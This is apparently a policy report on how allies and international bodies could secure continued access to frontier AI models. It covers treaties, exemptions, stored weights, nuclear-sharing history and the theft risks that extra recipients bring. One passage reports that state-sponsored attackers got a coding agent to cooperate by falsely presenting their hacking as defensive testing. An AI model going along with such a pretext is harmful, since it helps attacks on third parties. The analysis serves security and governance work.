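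The United States could have more voting power than its 52% share suggests, because companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares were left out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds mark alone. The only remaining check would be the founders' separate approval, which the draft treaty at the end of Forethought's 2026 note leaves out. This is easy to fix.

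### The EU AI Office's powers

No international body has guaranteed operational access to frontier models. The European Union comes closest to guaranteed testing access. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has had enforcement powers over companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU. As RUSI explains, Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act let the office demand documents, evaluate models and bring in independent experts. Access under Article 92 can be through a programming interface or other technical means, and can include source code.

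Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the European Commission can inspect a model before its release, and can restrict the model or fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Unlike Britain's agreements with developers, these powers do not depend on a company's consent.

These powers are regulatory, though. The Commission may evaluate a model to check whether a company is following the law or to investigate serious risks to the EU. It could not use a model obtained this way to defend its own networks. Its earlier access to GPT-5.5-Cyber did not come from these powers.

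The office is also small, with 36 people in its evaluation unit, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In July, after two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. 高 (2026) reported his remark for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

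Legal power can also make companies less forthcoming. RUSI reports that laboratories are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company gets advice when it shows the British institute a half-finished model, but it might worry that showing the same model to the AI Office would create evidence against it. And the AI Act, like a British statute, could not override an American order to withhold a model.

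In principle, a member state could benefit from an evaluation by learning which flaws to guard against. But the Commission decides on each request. The 27 members do not vote on every one, and they have no individual right to test the model. This avoids deadlock, though a government that disagrees with a decision can do little except complain or go to court.

### The UN's November 2026 call

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to start work on a common framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that it would include shared safety measures and approaches to testing, transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not manage this alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI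 risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted states to develop the framework within a year.

The call would not give the UN or its members early access to frontier models. Independent evaluators would need access for testing, but the proposal leaves open who they would work for and whether a developer could refuse them. Participants at the summit proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. These would help a country run an open model, but it would still need the developer's permission to use a closed one.

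AI also changes a lot in a year, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to finish the work. The UN's advantage is its broad membership. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion about AI. Some of them have different worries from the countries that lost access to Anthropic's models in June. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. The ability to stop a model may matter as much as access to it for a small country whose banks run on foreign AI.

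Two months earlier, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had gone further towards a permanent organisation. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they asked UN members to explore an institution to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of ability. They wanted independent evaluators to get enough access to assess risks, but on sharing AI's benefits they only warned against widening the gap in access between countries. The listed signatories include Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States or China.

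The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, commits its supporters to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. According to French president Emmanuel Macron, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it by the Barbados summit. All three appeals are for more scrutiny of models, which governments can agree on fairly easily because it doesn't require anyone to give up a lead.

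### Whether China should be a member

The case for including China is strongest if the body is meant to stop dangerous development everywhere. A ban that applied to American companies but not Chinese ones would move the frontier to China. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore suggest that the United States and China might lead the consortium together, and name Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both. Forethought's Intelsat report also accepts that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war.

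China's participation would also matter to countries that only want secure access. If the American and Chinese governments both promised hosted models to an international body, a member that lost American models could switch to Chinese ones the same day. If all the models were American, the Commerce Department could cut off the body's entire supply with another letter.

There is some historical evidence that such membership is possible. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946 but helped found the IAEA in 1957. Joining the IAEA required much less of it, since both superpowers kept their weapons and control of their laboratories. For AI, Belfield points to China's high-level participation in international AI summits, which have combined large meetings that include China with smaller ones for American allies. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI co-operation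 organisation and warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. China is evidently willing to discuss a shared institution, especially one that it helps to design.

Washington seems much less likely to give early models to a body with Chinese members, since fear of Chinese military use was one of its reasons for the June cut-off. If an international body gave all its members Mythos 5 before American agencies had patched their systems, China could look for the flaws those agencies were still trying to fix. The United States would presumably refuse to supply the body, and poorer members would lose the access that China's presence was supposed to make more secure. China would lose less because it has its own frontier developers.

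The Americans made a similar calculation about Intelsat. They kept the UN out of the negotiations because they feared that the Soviet Union would delay the talks and that developing countries would insist on equal votes. The exclusion did them little harm, because the rival Soviet system did not appear until 1971 and stayed small. China is a much stronger rival in AI than the Soviet Union was in communications satellites, and it can already offer excluded countries models only months behind the best.

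To get round this, Forethought's 2026 plan would invite China to join later as a non-founding member. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, even though Taiwan makes the chips the project would need. China could buy shares and votes, but it would have no say in the separate approval by founders and would hold no part of the encrypted weights. It would also have to stop training frontier models without the project's permission. Beijing seems unlikely to accept these terms unless it thinks it is about to lose the race, in which case Washington would have less reason to offer them.

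The choice is easier if the body has different members for different jobs. China could help set standards and report accidents without getting an early copy of anyone's model, and if it were left out, half of the world's home governments would be outside the rules. Early operational access to models that are good at hacking would have to stay with a smaller group for now. A worldwide ban on private development would need China from the start, which is a large part of why nobody is close to agreeing on one.

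## What makes a promise of access hold

The US government could break a promise of access whether it had made it to an ally or to an international body, because the developers and most of their servers would stay under American law. It would be most tempted to do so when access mattered most. If a new model were exceptionally good at hacking, an ally would urgently want to use it to find flaws in its own networks, while American officials would want to keep it at home until they had patched theirs. Keeping the promise when there is little reason to break it is therefore weak evidence that Washington would keep it in such a case.

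A promise is more believable if breaking it would take time or harm the party that made it, or if the recipient already holds what it was promised. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without a frontier developer to seek standing assurances from producing states, like those that governments negotiate for energy and defence supplies. These would include published criteria for restricting access, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies. Possible safeguards range from a published rule, which Washington could adopt alone, to a treaty. The June 2026 cut-off is a useful test of each.

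### Published criteria and advance notice

The mildest safeguard would have the Commerce Department publish how dangerous a model must be before the department restricts it, who decides, and how much warning users get. The department could still withdraw a model, but users could better predict when it would. Woodward and Rogoyski want producing states to publish these rules because, they argue, unexplained letters create as much uncertainty as possible and push customers towards rival suppliers.

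With published criteria, Anthropic could have argued in June that Fable 5 fell below the threshold, since it said that much weaker models could do the same. Two weeks' notice would have helped more, because it would have lasted until 26 June. If the talks had gone at the same pace, users would have lost Fable 5 for about five days instead of 19.

But any government would insist on an exception for emergencies, and officials who feared that Chinese military intelligence might use the models would probably have invoked it that Friday. Notice clauses in commercial contracts, which Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend, have a similar weakness, because a developer cannot give its customers two weeks' warning of an order that takes effect at once.

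### Exemptions agreed in advance

The US government could instead name, in advance, foreign institutions that would keep their access during a restriction. If the Commerce Department had already drawn up a list of allied agencies by June, those agencies might have lost Mythos 5 for only a weekend, instead of waiting two weeks for a list that left them out.

An exemption drafted during a crisis also gives Washington a chance to bargain. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that allies may have to accept limits on Chinese technology, or buy American products, to regain access. They point to the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export conditions and limits on co-operation with China in return for an AI partnership. Agreeing on the list beforehand wouldn't end this bargaining, but the ally would still have the model while it bargained.

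The department could still remove an agency from the exemption list, so an exemption would be worth much more if the department first had to give written reasons and several months' notice, at least to agencies that had followed the security rules.

### Priority for cyber defenders

Washington might find it easier to exempt people who do a particular job, such as cyber defense, from restrictions on AI access than to exempt a whole country. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, sets out how developers could do this. It calls the idea "differential access", which means shaping who gets AI with advanced hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers.

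Under IAPS's proposal, a developer would first assess how well its model can hack. It would then judge possible users by how securely they could handle the model and how much other people depend on their work. The developer would promote a low-risk model widely and release a riskier one to vetted users under monitoring. Only a few selected defenders would get the most dangerous models. IAPS wants defenders to have an advantage even then.

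In one of the report's example schemes, the model's owner, which might be a government, would use the model to attack a client's network as a hostile state might, and then tell the client what it found. Clients would not use the model themselves, so a foreign hospital system could benefit without an account that anyone could cut off, although it would still depend on the owner's willingness to run the tests.

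If such a scheme had existed in June and the order had allowed for it, Anthropic could have shut the general public out of Fable 5 and kept serving defenders it had already verified, such as the people protecting a power grid. But the letter contained no exception for defenders, and a developer's own scheme can't override a government order. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want access to continue for allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders even when a producing state restricts everyone else.

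Neither of the two tests for choosing defenders depends on nationality, but American proposals tend to favour Americans. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy publication, proposes giving full-strength cyber tools to federal agencies, critical infrastructure operators and cleared contractors. Even these groups may have to wait for access. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* reports that federal agencies and infrastructure operators seem less involved than big technology firms in the developers' current programmes. An allied agency would compete with them for places.

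Giving defenders priority would also cover only some of the uses a government might want. A foreign ministry that used a frontier model to prepare for trade talks would lose access when the public did.

### Servers on the recipient's soil

In June, moving the servers abroad would have been a weaker safeguard than an exemption. The legal duty fell on Anthropic as the supplier of the models, so, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain, businesses that used them through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else. The letter also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. If Anthropic had been running Mythos 5 for the British government in a British data centre, it would almost certainly have switched it off there too.

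Local servers would give the recipient country some legal power over the company. If the American government ordered the company to cut off Britain, a British court could order it to keep the service running. The company would probably obey the American government, which could do it far more damage.

The operator's nationality therefore matters more than the building's location. To run the model without Anthropic's help, a British agency or company would need the weights. Washington could then threaten the operator but could not simply order it to switch the model off.

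### A stored copy of the weights

A ministry with its own copy of Fable 5, and the computers to run it, would still have had the model on the morning of Saturday 13 June. The US government could have told American engineers to stop helping and refused to supply the next version, but it could not have cut off access to the copy. The allied project that Belfield proposes could distribute weights in this way, with monitoring to stop the holders from passing on copies or retraining the model to do dangerous things.

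This safeguard would have been little help in June, because Anthropic had released the two models only three days before the order. Unless a copy had arrived almost immediately, the ministry would have been storing an older Claude model, which the order did not cover. A stored copy would be more useful if a cut-off lasted a long time or covered everything a developer sold. It would also become outdated, as the copies in an AI fuel bank would, and storing it would create another place from which the model could be stolen.

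Few developers are likely to hand over the weights of their best models, so Woodward and Rogoyski's advice mostly concerns open models. They advise governments to store the weights in their own country, with enough computing power to run them, because a download site can close as easily as a hosted service. They also advise organisations to have two independent suppliers, preferably under different home governments, and to practise switching to the stored model. They estimate that this kind of national infrastructure would cost between tens and low hundreds of millions of dollars. Training a frontier model would cost billions, and the cost would rise every year.

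The US government gives its own agencies similar advice. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a presidential memorandum from June 2026 that tells national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

Open models are politically vulnerable because Washington has reportedly considered restricting the use of Chinese ones in the United States. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) points out that if allies had to do the same, the US government would control both their main supply and their fallback. A country that had already stored the weights could keep running them, but only if it was willing to displease Washington.

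Woodward and Rogoyski want countries to put the loss of access on their national risk registers and to train and keep people who can run these systems. They also warn against neglecting ordinary security. Most AI-run attacks so far have used unpatched software, default passwords and exposed services. They argue that fixing those problems would almost certainly give a country with little money more protection than training a model.

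### Treaty obligations

A treaty could protect hosted access without requiring anyone to hand over a copy of the model. If the Senate had approved a treaty guaranteeing certain British agencies access, and American courts could enforce it, the June letter could not lawfully have covered those agencies. Anthropic would have had a legal reason to leave their accounts on.

The treaty's value would depend on its exceptions. If it let either side suspend co-operation whenever it judged its security to be at risk, the Commerce Department would have made that judgement on 12 June. Without such a clause, the United States might never sign. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest a more modest start, in which friendly states would agree on norms for continued access, emergency exemptions and restraint in using access as a weapon. Such norms would have given allies grounds for complaint in June, but probably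 little else.

Britain faced most of the same problems with the atomic bomb. It lost American co-operation that two presidents had promised, and recovered it 12 years later under a different kind of agreement.

### The British-American nuclear precedent

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in August 1943 to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, barred each country from using the weapon against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Scientists would exchange research fully, but information about building and running large plants, which Britain would badly need after the war, would be shared only under case-by-case arrangements.

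In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met again at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and agreed that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died the following April, and the American officials responsible for the matter had no authenticated copy of the agreement. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. Churchill sent him a photograph of it in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

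Harry Truman also made a promise in November 1945, when he signed a memorandum with Britain and Canada calling for "full and effective cooperation". When Britain then asked for help with plutonium production, Truman replied that he had understood the memorandum to cover only basic science, not the design of plants, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department paper from the early 1950s. American officials also disliked the idea of plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

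Congress then ended most of the exchange by law. According to Brown's history of the period, the bill introduced by Senator Brien McMahon originally offered some prospect of sharing scientific information abroad. The final version, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, prohibited exchanges with other nations on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. It set heavy penalties for passing on restricted data, including death in the most serious cases.

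The act made an exception for international agreements, but only for later ones that the Senate or Congress had approved. The Quebec Agreement didn't qualify because it predated the act and neither had approved it. Most members of Congress could not have defended it anyway, because Congress did not learn of it until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Churchill told Parliament that he showed McMahon the text at the British embassy in Washington in January 1952 (Hansard, 1954).

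Not everyone in the British government thought the Americans had broken their word. *Memorandum of Conversation*, a 1953 record by the American diplomat MacArthur, reports the British ambassador's private view that the wartime agreements had obviously been meant only for the war. The Hyde Park text does extend cooperation beyond the war. Still, the disagreement shows how little protection a few secret lines gave Britain once the people who had written them were gone.

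Britain had uranium ore that the United States wanted. The two countries had been dividing new ore equally since July 1946, and it was piling up in Britain while the American programme ran short. By November 1947 the British had 3,250 tons. The State Department wanted most of it shipped to Canada or the United States, and also wanted to end Britain's right to be consulted before the bomb was used.

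Washington had more leverage, because Britain needed American money to recover from the war. Forrestal, then defence secretary, recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Senator Arthur Vandenberg had warned he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the State Department did not get what it wanted. In January 1948 the governments replaced the Quebec Agreement with a new understanding. The United States got most of the available ore, and Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas. Even the exchanges disappointed the British, and Arneson blamed the 1946 act.

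Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952. An American newspaper article from that month, preserved in Papers Past's *SHARING ATOM SECRETS*, predicted that Britain would now offer to trade information on very different terms and that the law would almost certainly change. Congress had relaxed the law slightly in 1951 and did so again later, but it did not allow the exchange of weapon designs until Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

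The amendment of 2 July 1958 let the president share weapons data to improve an ally's designs, but only with a country that had "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". That condition is still in the U.S. Code's *International cooperation* section. Britain and the United States signed their Mutual Defence Agreement the next day, and its preamble states that both countries had made such progress. The United States also agreed to sell Britain a complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, with fuel for ten years.

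### Executive promises, statutes and bargaining power

The agreements of 1943 and 1944 were a president's secret promises, so they gave Britain no claim on his successor or on a Congress that had never heard of them. The White House's decision in October 2026 to let developers share models with British testers again is an even weaker assurance, because no published document records its terms.

The 1946 act shows that a statute can cancel an executive promise without anyone openly deciding to break it. After Congress changed the law in 1958, co-operation had a legal basis that no official could remove with a letter. Allies that want lasting access to AI models therefore need the support of Congress as well as the president.

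Yet the 1958 agreement doesn't guarantee access in the sense used here. The text in the United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (1959) lets each country withhold anything it thinks would create an unreasonable risk to its own security if shared. An AI treaty with the same clause would have allowed the June cut-off. The agreement is much stricter about leaving. Neither country could end the exchange of information on its own during the first ten years, and after that, a country had to give a year's notice before the end of a five-year term.

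The co-operation has lasted for more than 60 years despite that clause, probably because both sides kept benefiting. Britain's weapons programme made it legally eligible for the co-operation in 1958. The Soviet launch of Sputnik the previous October had given Washington another reason to want capable allies.

Britain regained American help after showing that it could manage without it, but no ally has a realistic path to gaining that kind of bargaining power with frontier models. Britain's skill in testing these models does not make up for its dependence on them.

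### What allies could withhold

Several allies control things that American developers need. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in lithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates manufacturing of the most advanced chips. Belfield adds cheap industrial electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia, and AI researchers in Britain and Canada. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to use strengths like these when they negotiate for American chips, cloud services and models, to secure an enforceable promise of continued access.

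Most of this leverage would work too slowly to help in a sudden cut-off. If the Dutch government had stopped ASML's exports on 13 June, chip factories would have kept running on the machines they had. American developers might not have felt the effect for a year or more, but Fable 5 was back in 19 days. A halt to Taiwanese chip shipments would hurt sooner, but it would also deprive Taiwan of its best customers.

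Energy and talent are harder still to use as threats. A government that cut off a data centre's power would scare away the next investor, and the developer could move much of the work elsewhere. European industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much as American, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so only a few countries have cheap power to offer. Researchers choose their own employers, and no minister in London or Ottawa can order them to stay at home. Their choices could still shift the balance over several years, and the paper cites figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80% in 2025 alone.

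Allies would have more influence if they acted together. Belfield describes a joint project without the United States that would combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Withholding those resources would slow an American project, even if the allies' own model was never as good. Belfield calls the joint project very much a second-best option for the allies, but thinks the possibility might persuade Washington to include them properly.

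Belfield also doubts that the threat is credible, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States to defend them against China. If Washington threatened to withdraw that protection, they would have to defend themselves or hope that Britain or France would give them a security guarantee, and Belfield finds both doubtful. Taiwan, which has the most valuable thing to withhold, would probably also lose the most by withholding it. Britain was in a similar position in 1947, when it held stocks of uranium and a US senator was threatening its aid.

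Allies could reduce this problem by writing the exchange into a treaty before a crisis. The Netherlands, for example, might promise American chip makers priority for new lithography machines, with the promise lapsing if Washington suspended Dutch access to frontier models for more than 30 days. The Dutch government would not have to decide whether to retaliate while also worrying about its defence. Taiwan could ask for a similar clause, but Washington would know that Taiwan could not let it operate for long without harming itself.

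## How extra recipients change the risk of theft and misuse

Washington's main security argument against guaranteeing its allies access to frontier AI is that every new recipient creates another opportunity for thieves to steal it or careless officials to mishandle it. This argument combines four risks, and adding recipients does not increase all of them in the same way.

Thieves might steal the weights, an official with a legitimate account might misuse the model, or someone might reveal what an unreleased model can do. The company or government that runs the model might also read a foreign government's secret queries.

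Adding recipients makes theft of the weights more likely only if each one gets a copy. Misuse becomes more likely as more people have accounts, although a host can monitor how people use a hosted model and stop misuse. Leaks also become more likely as more people learn about a model, and the form of access makes little difference, because an official who has only read a briefing can repeat it. The host can read a recipient's queries only if it runs the model, and this puts only that recipient's secrets at risk.

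### The chance of at least one theft

Suppose each holder of the weights has a 2% chance of having them stolen each year, independently of the other holders. The chance that all *n* holders get through a year without a theft is then 0.98ⁿ. More generally, if each holder's yearly risk is *p*, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each holder of the weights independently has a 2% chance of having them stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 2% when only the developer has them. It rises to 9.6% with five holders, such as the developer and four allied governments, and to 45.5% with thirty.

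One breach is enough to cause most of the damage, because a thief can keep copying the stolen model file. The thief would still need computers to run the model, but nobody could monitor its use or switch it off.

The 2% is invented, and real holders would have different levels of risk. If four of the five had a yearly risk of 1% and the fifth had a risk of 10%, the combined yearly risk would be 13.5%. Without the fifth, it would be 3.9%. The choice of recipients can therefore matter more than their number, especially since a thief can look for the weakest one.

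Real risks aren't independent either. If all the holders used the same data centre software, one flaw could expose them all in the same week. For a given risk per holder, such clustering lowers the chance of at least one breach in a year, because the breaches are concentrated in fewer years. That chance would stay at 2% for any number of holders if breaches always coincided, but would be 10% for five holders and 60% for thirty if they never did. The formula's answers lie between these extremes, and nobody has the data to say where the real figure would fall.

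The few known cases suggest that recipients deserve attention as a source of leaks. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The clear case was LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. Its weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel and colleagues recount. The other leak involved the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's own servers. A government agency with cleared staff should, however, protect weights better than a loose group of researchers.

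### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines security levels for model weights by the attackers each level should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers have already used against real systems.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
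| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login and basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Monitoring of every copy of the weights on the network |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Restricted software for reaching the weights; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
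| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use; eight independent layers |

The SL4 hardware limit on how fast data can leave works because frontier models are large. If a model took up two terabytes and the hardware let out one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy it. Some of the experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would obstruct legitimate work. A developer that sent weights to an ally would have to make an exception to the limit or carry the copy out on a disk.

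The experts also disagreed about how many people should be allowed to access the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen. Each ally with its own copy would need its own engineers, so even a handful of recipients could reach that limit.

Developers' security has improved since September 2024, when Belfield wrote that none met SL3. By 2026 they were roughly at that level, according to the newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which also credits Anthropic with some measures close to SL4. This is an estimate rather than an audit, but if it is right, the leading companies can probably stop criminals and disgruntled employees but not a determined foreign state.

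Anthropic has since acknowledged that it has more to do on security. On 30 November its chief executive said that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that one purpose was to improve the security of the weights, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

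SL5 is further away. In 2024 RAND called it "currently not possible" and expected developers to need help from national security agencies. Specialists have since drafted an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who worked on the RAND report, has proposed a national effort to reach that level.

The case against sharing copies depends partly on the developer's own security, because extra copies raise the risk of theft by a smaller proportion when that security is weak. Suppose state hackers had a 20% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer. Four more holders with a 2% risk each would raise the total to about 26%, an increase of less than a third. If the developer's own risk were only 2%, the same four holders would make a theft almost five times as likely. As American developers improve their security, copies held elsewhere will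 account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

### Hosted access from one site

Belfield would keep the allied project's computers in the United States under American security. If partners used the model remotely, the *n* in the formula would be the number of copies rather than the number of countries. A developer may already run copies in several data centres, but giving other countries accounts would not require any more.

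Belfield's other option, sending weights to licensed organisations in each country, would mean that the number of copies again grows with the number of recipients. A stored copy of the weights is therefore both the safeguard that best protects a recipient against a cut-off and the one that adds most to the risk of theft.

Thieves can still steal a recipient's account when access is hosted. If each recipient had a 2% yearly chance of losing control of an account, the formula would again give a 45.5% chance that at least one of thirty recipients would do so in a year. But the thief could use the model only until the host noticed, and could not take a copy of it. In a similar case in April 2026, an unauthorised group used access meant for a contractor to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company launched Project Glasswing, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

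Legitimate-looking accounts can do serious harm too. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the attackers got the model to cooperate by telling it that it was doing defensive testing, then used it for 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A corrupt official in an allied cyber agency could tell the same lie more plausibly. Anthropic could detect the group because it was running the model. If the attackers had run stolen weights on their own computers, the company would have had no activity to inspect.

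American companies already give some outsiders much more access than a hosted account provides. In November Anthropic said it had given staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" for testing (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

### What the host can see

A host has to monitor its users' activity to catch misuse. RAND includes automated and manual monitoring of suspicious queries at SL3. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls for outside evaluators that include logging their sessions and reviewing their query patterns.

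A foreign government may find hosted access hard to accept because the developer's logs could expose sensitive information. If an Australian agency asked a hosted model to search Australia's tax system for flaws, the logs might contain a list of those flaws and instructions for exploiting them. An intelligence analyst's questions might reveal whom the agency was watching. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with the right legal order can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad.

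Hosting a model at one site limits the number of copies, but it also collects the recipients' secrets there. Australia might trust the US with some of its secrets, since the two countries already share intelligence. France or the UAE would have more reason to worry. Even a completely trustworthy host would be a tempting target, because a hacker who reached its logs might find the weaknesses of thirty governments.

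Encrypting all queries would prevent the host from reading them, but it would also prevent the host from spotting an official who was using the model to attack someone. Confidential computing, which keeps data protected inside a chip while the chip processes it, might eventually make this encryption practical. RAND recommends the technology for protecting weights, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

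As a compromise, software could screen the queries and delete most of them within days, while a joint team from both governments reviewed the few that looked dangerous. The recipient could also divide its work, using the hosted frontier model to check widely used software and an open model on its own computers for its most secret systems. It would then have to accept worse performance on the secret systems, which are often the ones it cares about most.

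### Klaus Fuchs and the American spies

Klaus Fuchs is the best-known example of the risk of trusting allies with secrets. A German-born physicist and communist, he became a British citizen in 1942. He came to the United States with a British scientific mission and joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1944. While working there, he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. American security officers had relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe. His confession in January 1950 helped end talks about renewing British-American atomic co-operation.

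Americans were spying for the Soviet Union at the same time. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist at Los Alamos, independently gave it information about the same bomb. David Greenglass, an American soldier working there as a machinist, passed on sketches of the bomb's parts. George Koval, who was born in Iowa, reported on atomic plants in Tennessee and Ohio. If the United States had excluded every Briton, the Soviet Union would have lost its best source but would still have had these three.

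However, the British mission at Los Alamos had more known spies per head than the American staff, because it had only about two dozen members while the laboratory employed thousands of Americans. The mission's rate is based on one man, which is too small a sample to be useful. The case is a better argument for checking an ally's vetting than for excluding the ally.

Fuchs is also a poor comparison for hosted access. He worked inside the laboratory and understood how to build the bomb, so his closest equivalent today would be a foreign engineer at an American AI company, rather than an official in London with an account. Los Alamos was on American soil and had American guards, but that did not stop him. Belfield's plan to keep the computers in the United States would do more to protect the weights than to protect what people know.

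Knowledge about frontier AI is difficult to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways outsiders can obtain the techniques that improve AI systems, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A recipient with ordinary hosted access would learn few of those techniques, but it would learn what the model could do, and an official could pass that on in a sentence. A rival that heard an unreleased model was finding flaws in a particular browser could start searching the same code before the vendor had fixed them.

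The developer can leak this kind of information even if no ally is involved. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic revealed details of Mythos Preview before the company meant to announce it.

### The risks of leaving others out

A fair comparison has to include the breaches that sharing a model might prevent. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread with the help of a hacking tool that the NSA had developed and then lost. It infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, by RAND's count, and disrupted hospitals across Britain. US allies suffered much of the damage from the NSA's failure to protect the tool.

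Damage can travel in the other direction too. Later that year, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with a program called NotPetya, which spread through companies' networks and hit the American drug maker Merck, among others. RAND cites estimates of more than $10 billion in total damage. If early access to a model could help an ally stop such an attack from spreading, American companies would also benefit. The Five Eyes also exchange intelligence, so a weakness in one member's network might expose another's secrets.

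Delaying allies' access to new models has become more dangerous. The time between the discovery of a software flaw and proof that someone can exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. An ally that waits 30 days for a model could be defending its networks with older tools while attackers find new flaws.

This is a good reason to give allied defenders hosted access, but not to give them the weights. It is a weaker reason for allies that don't install existing patches, because finding more flaws won't make them safe.

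Exclusion might also encourage theft, because an excluded government has more to gain from stealing a model, and people who think the exclusion is unjust may be willing to help. The Soviet Union was a wartime ally of the United States when its spies entered the atomic bomb project, but Washington had not offered it access. Theodore Hall, a Los Alamos physicist who passed secrets to the Soviets, later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb.

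A rival government might accept guaranteed access and still try to steal the model's weights, because the supplier would keep control of a hosted model. China has its own frontier developers and would want American technical secrets either way. Guaranteed access seems more likely to reduce the motive for theft in a country like the UAE, which has money and ambition but no realistic prospect of matching the leading American models.

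A rival that could not obtain a model might try to damage it instead. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges that were not connected to the internet. A government that feared an opponent's lead could attack a data centre in a similar way. Serving every recipient from one site would make it a more attractive target, so a hosted arrangement needs a backup site, even though that means another copy of the weights to protect.

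### Matching access to risk

Hurel and colleagues offer a practical way to decide how much access a recipient should get. They rate seven types of access against the main ways each could go wrong. A high rating means the access is a primary route for the threat, and a medium rating means it makes the threat meaningfully easier. The table gives some of their ratings.

| What the outsider can do | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen login details |
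|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries and see the answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| See test data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Medium |

Letting recipients send queries carries some risk of theft because rivals can train their own models on the answers, which is called distillation. The high rating for exposing test results fits the concern about leaked knowledge, since attackers can learn from a report which safeguards fail, even if it doesn't include the weights.

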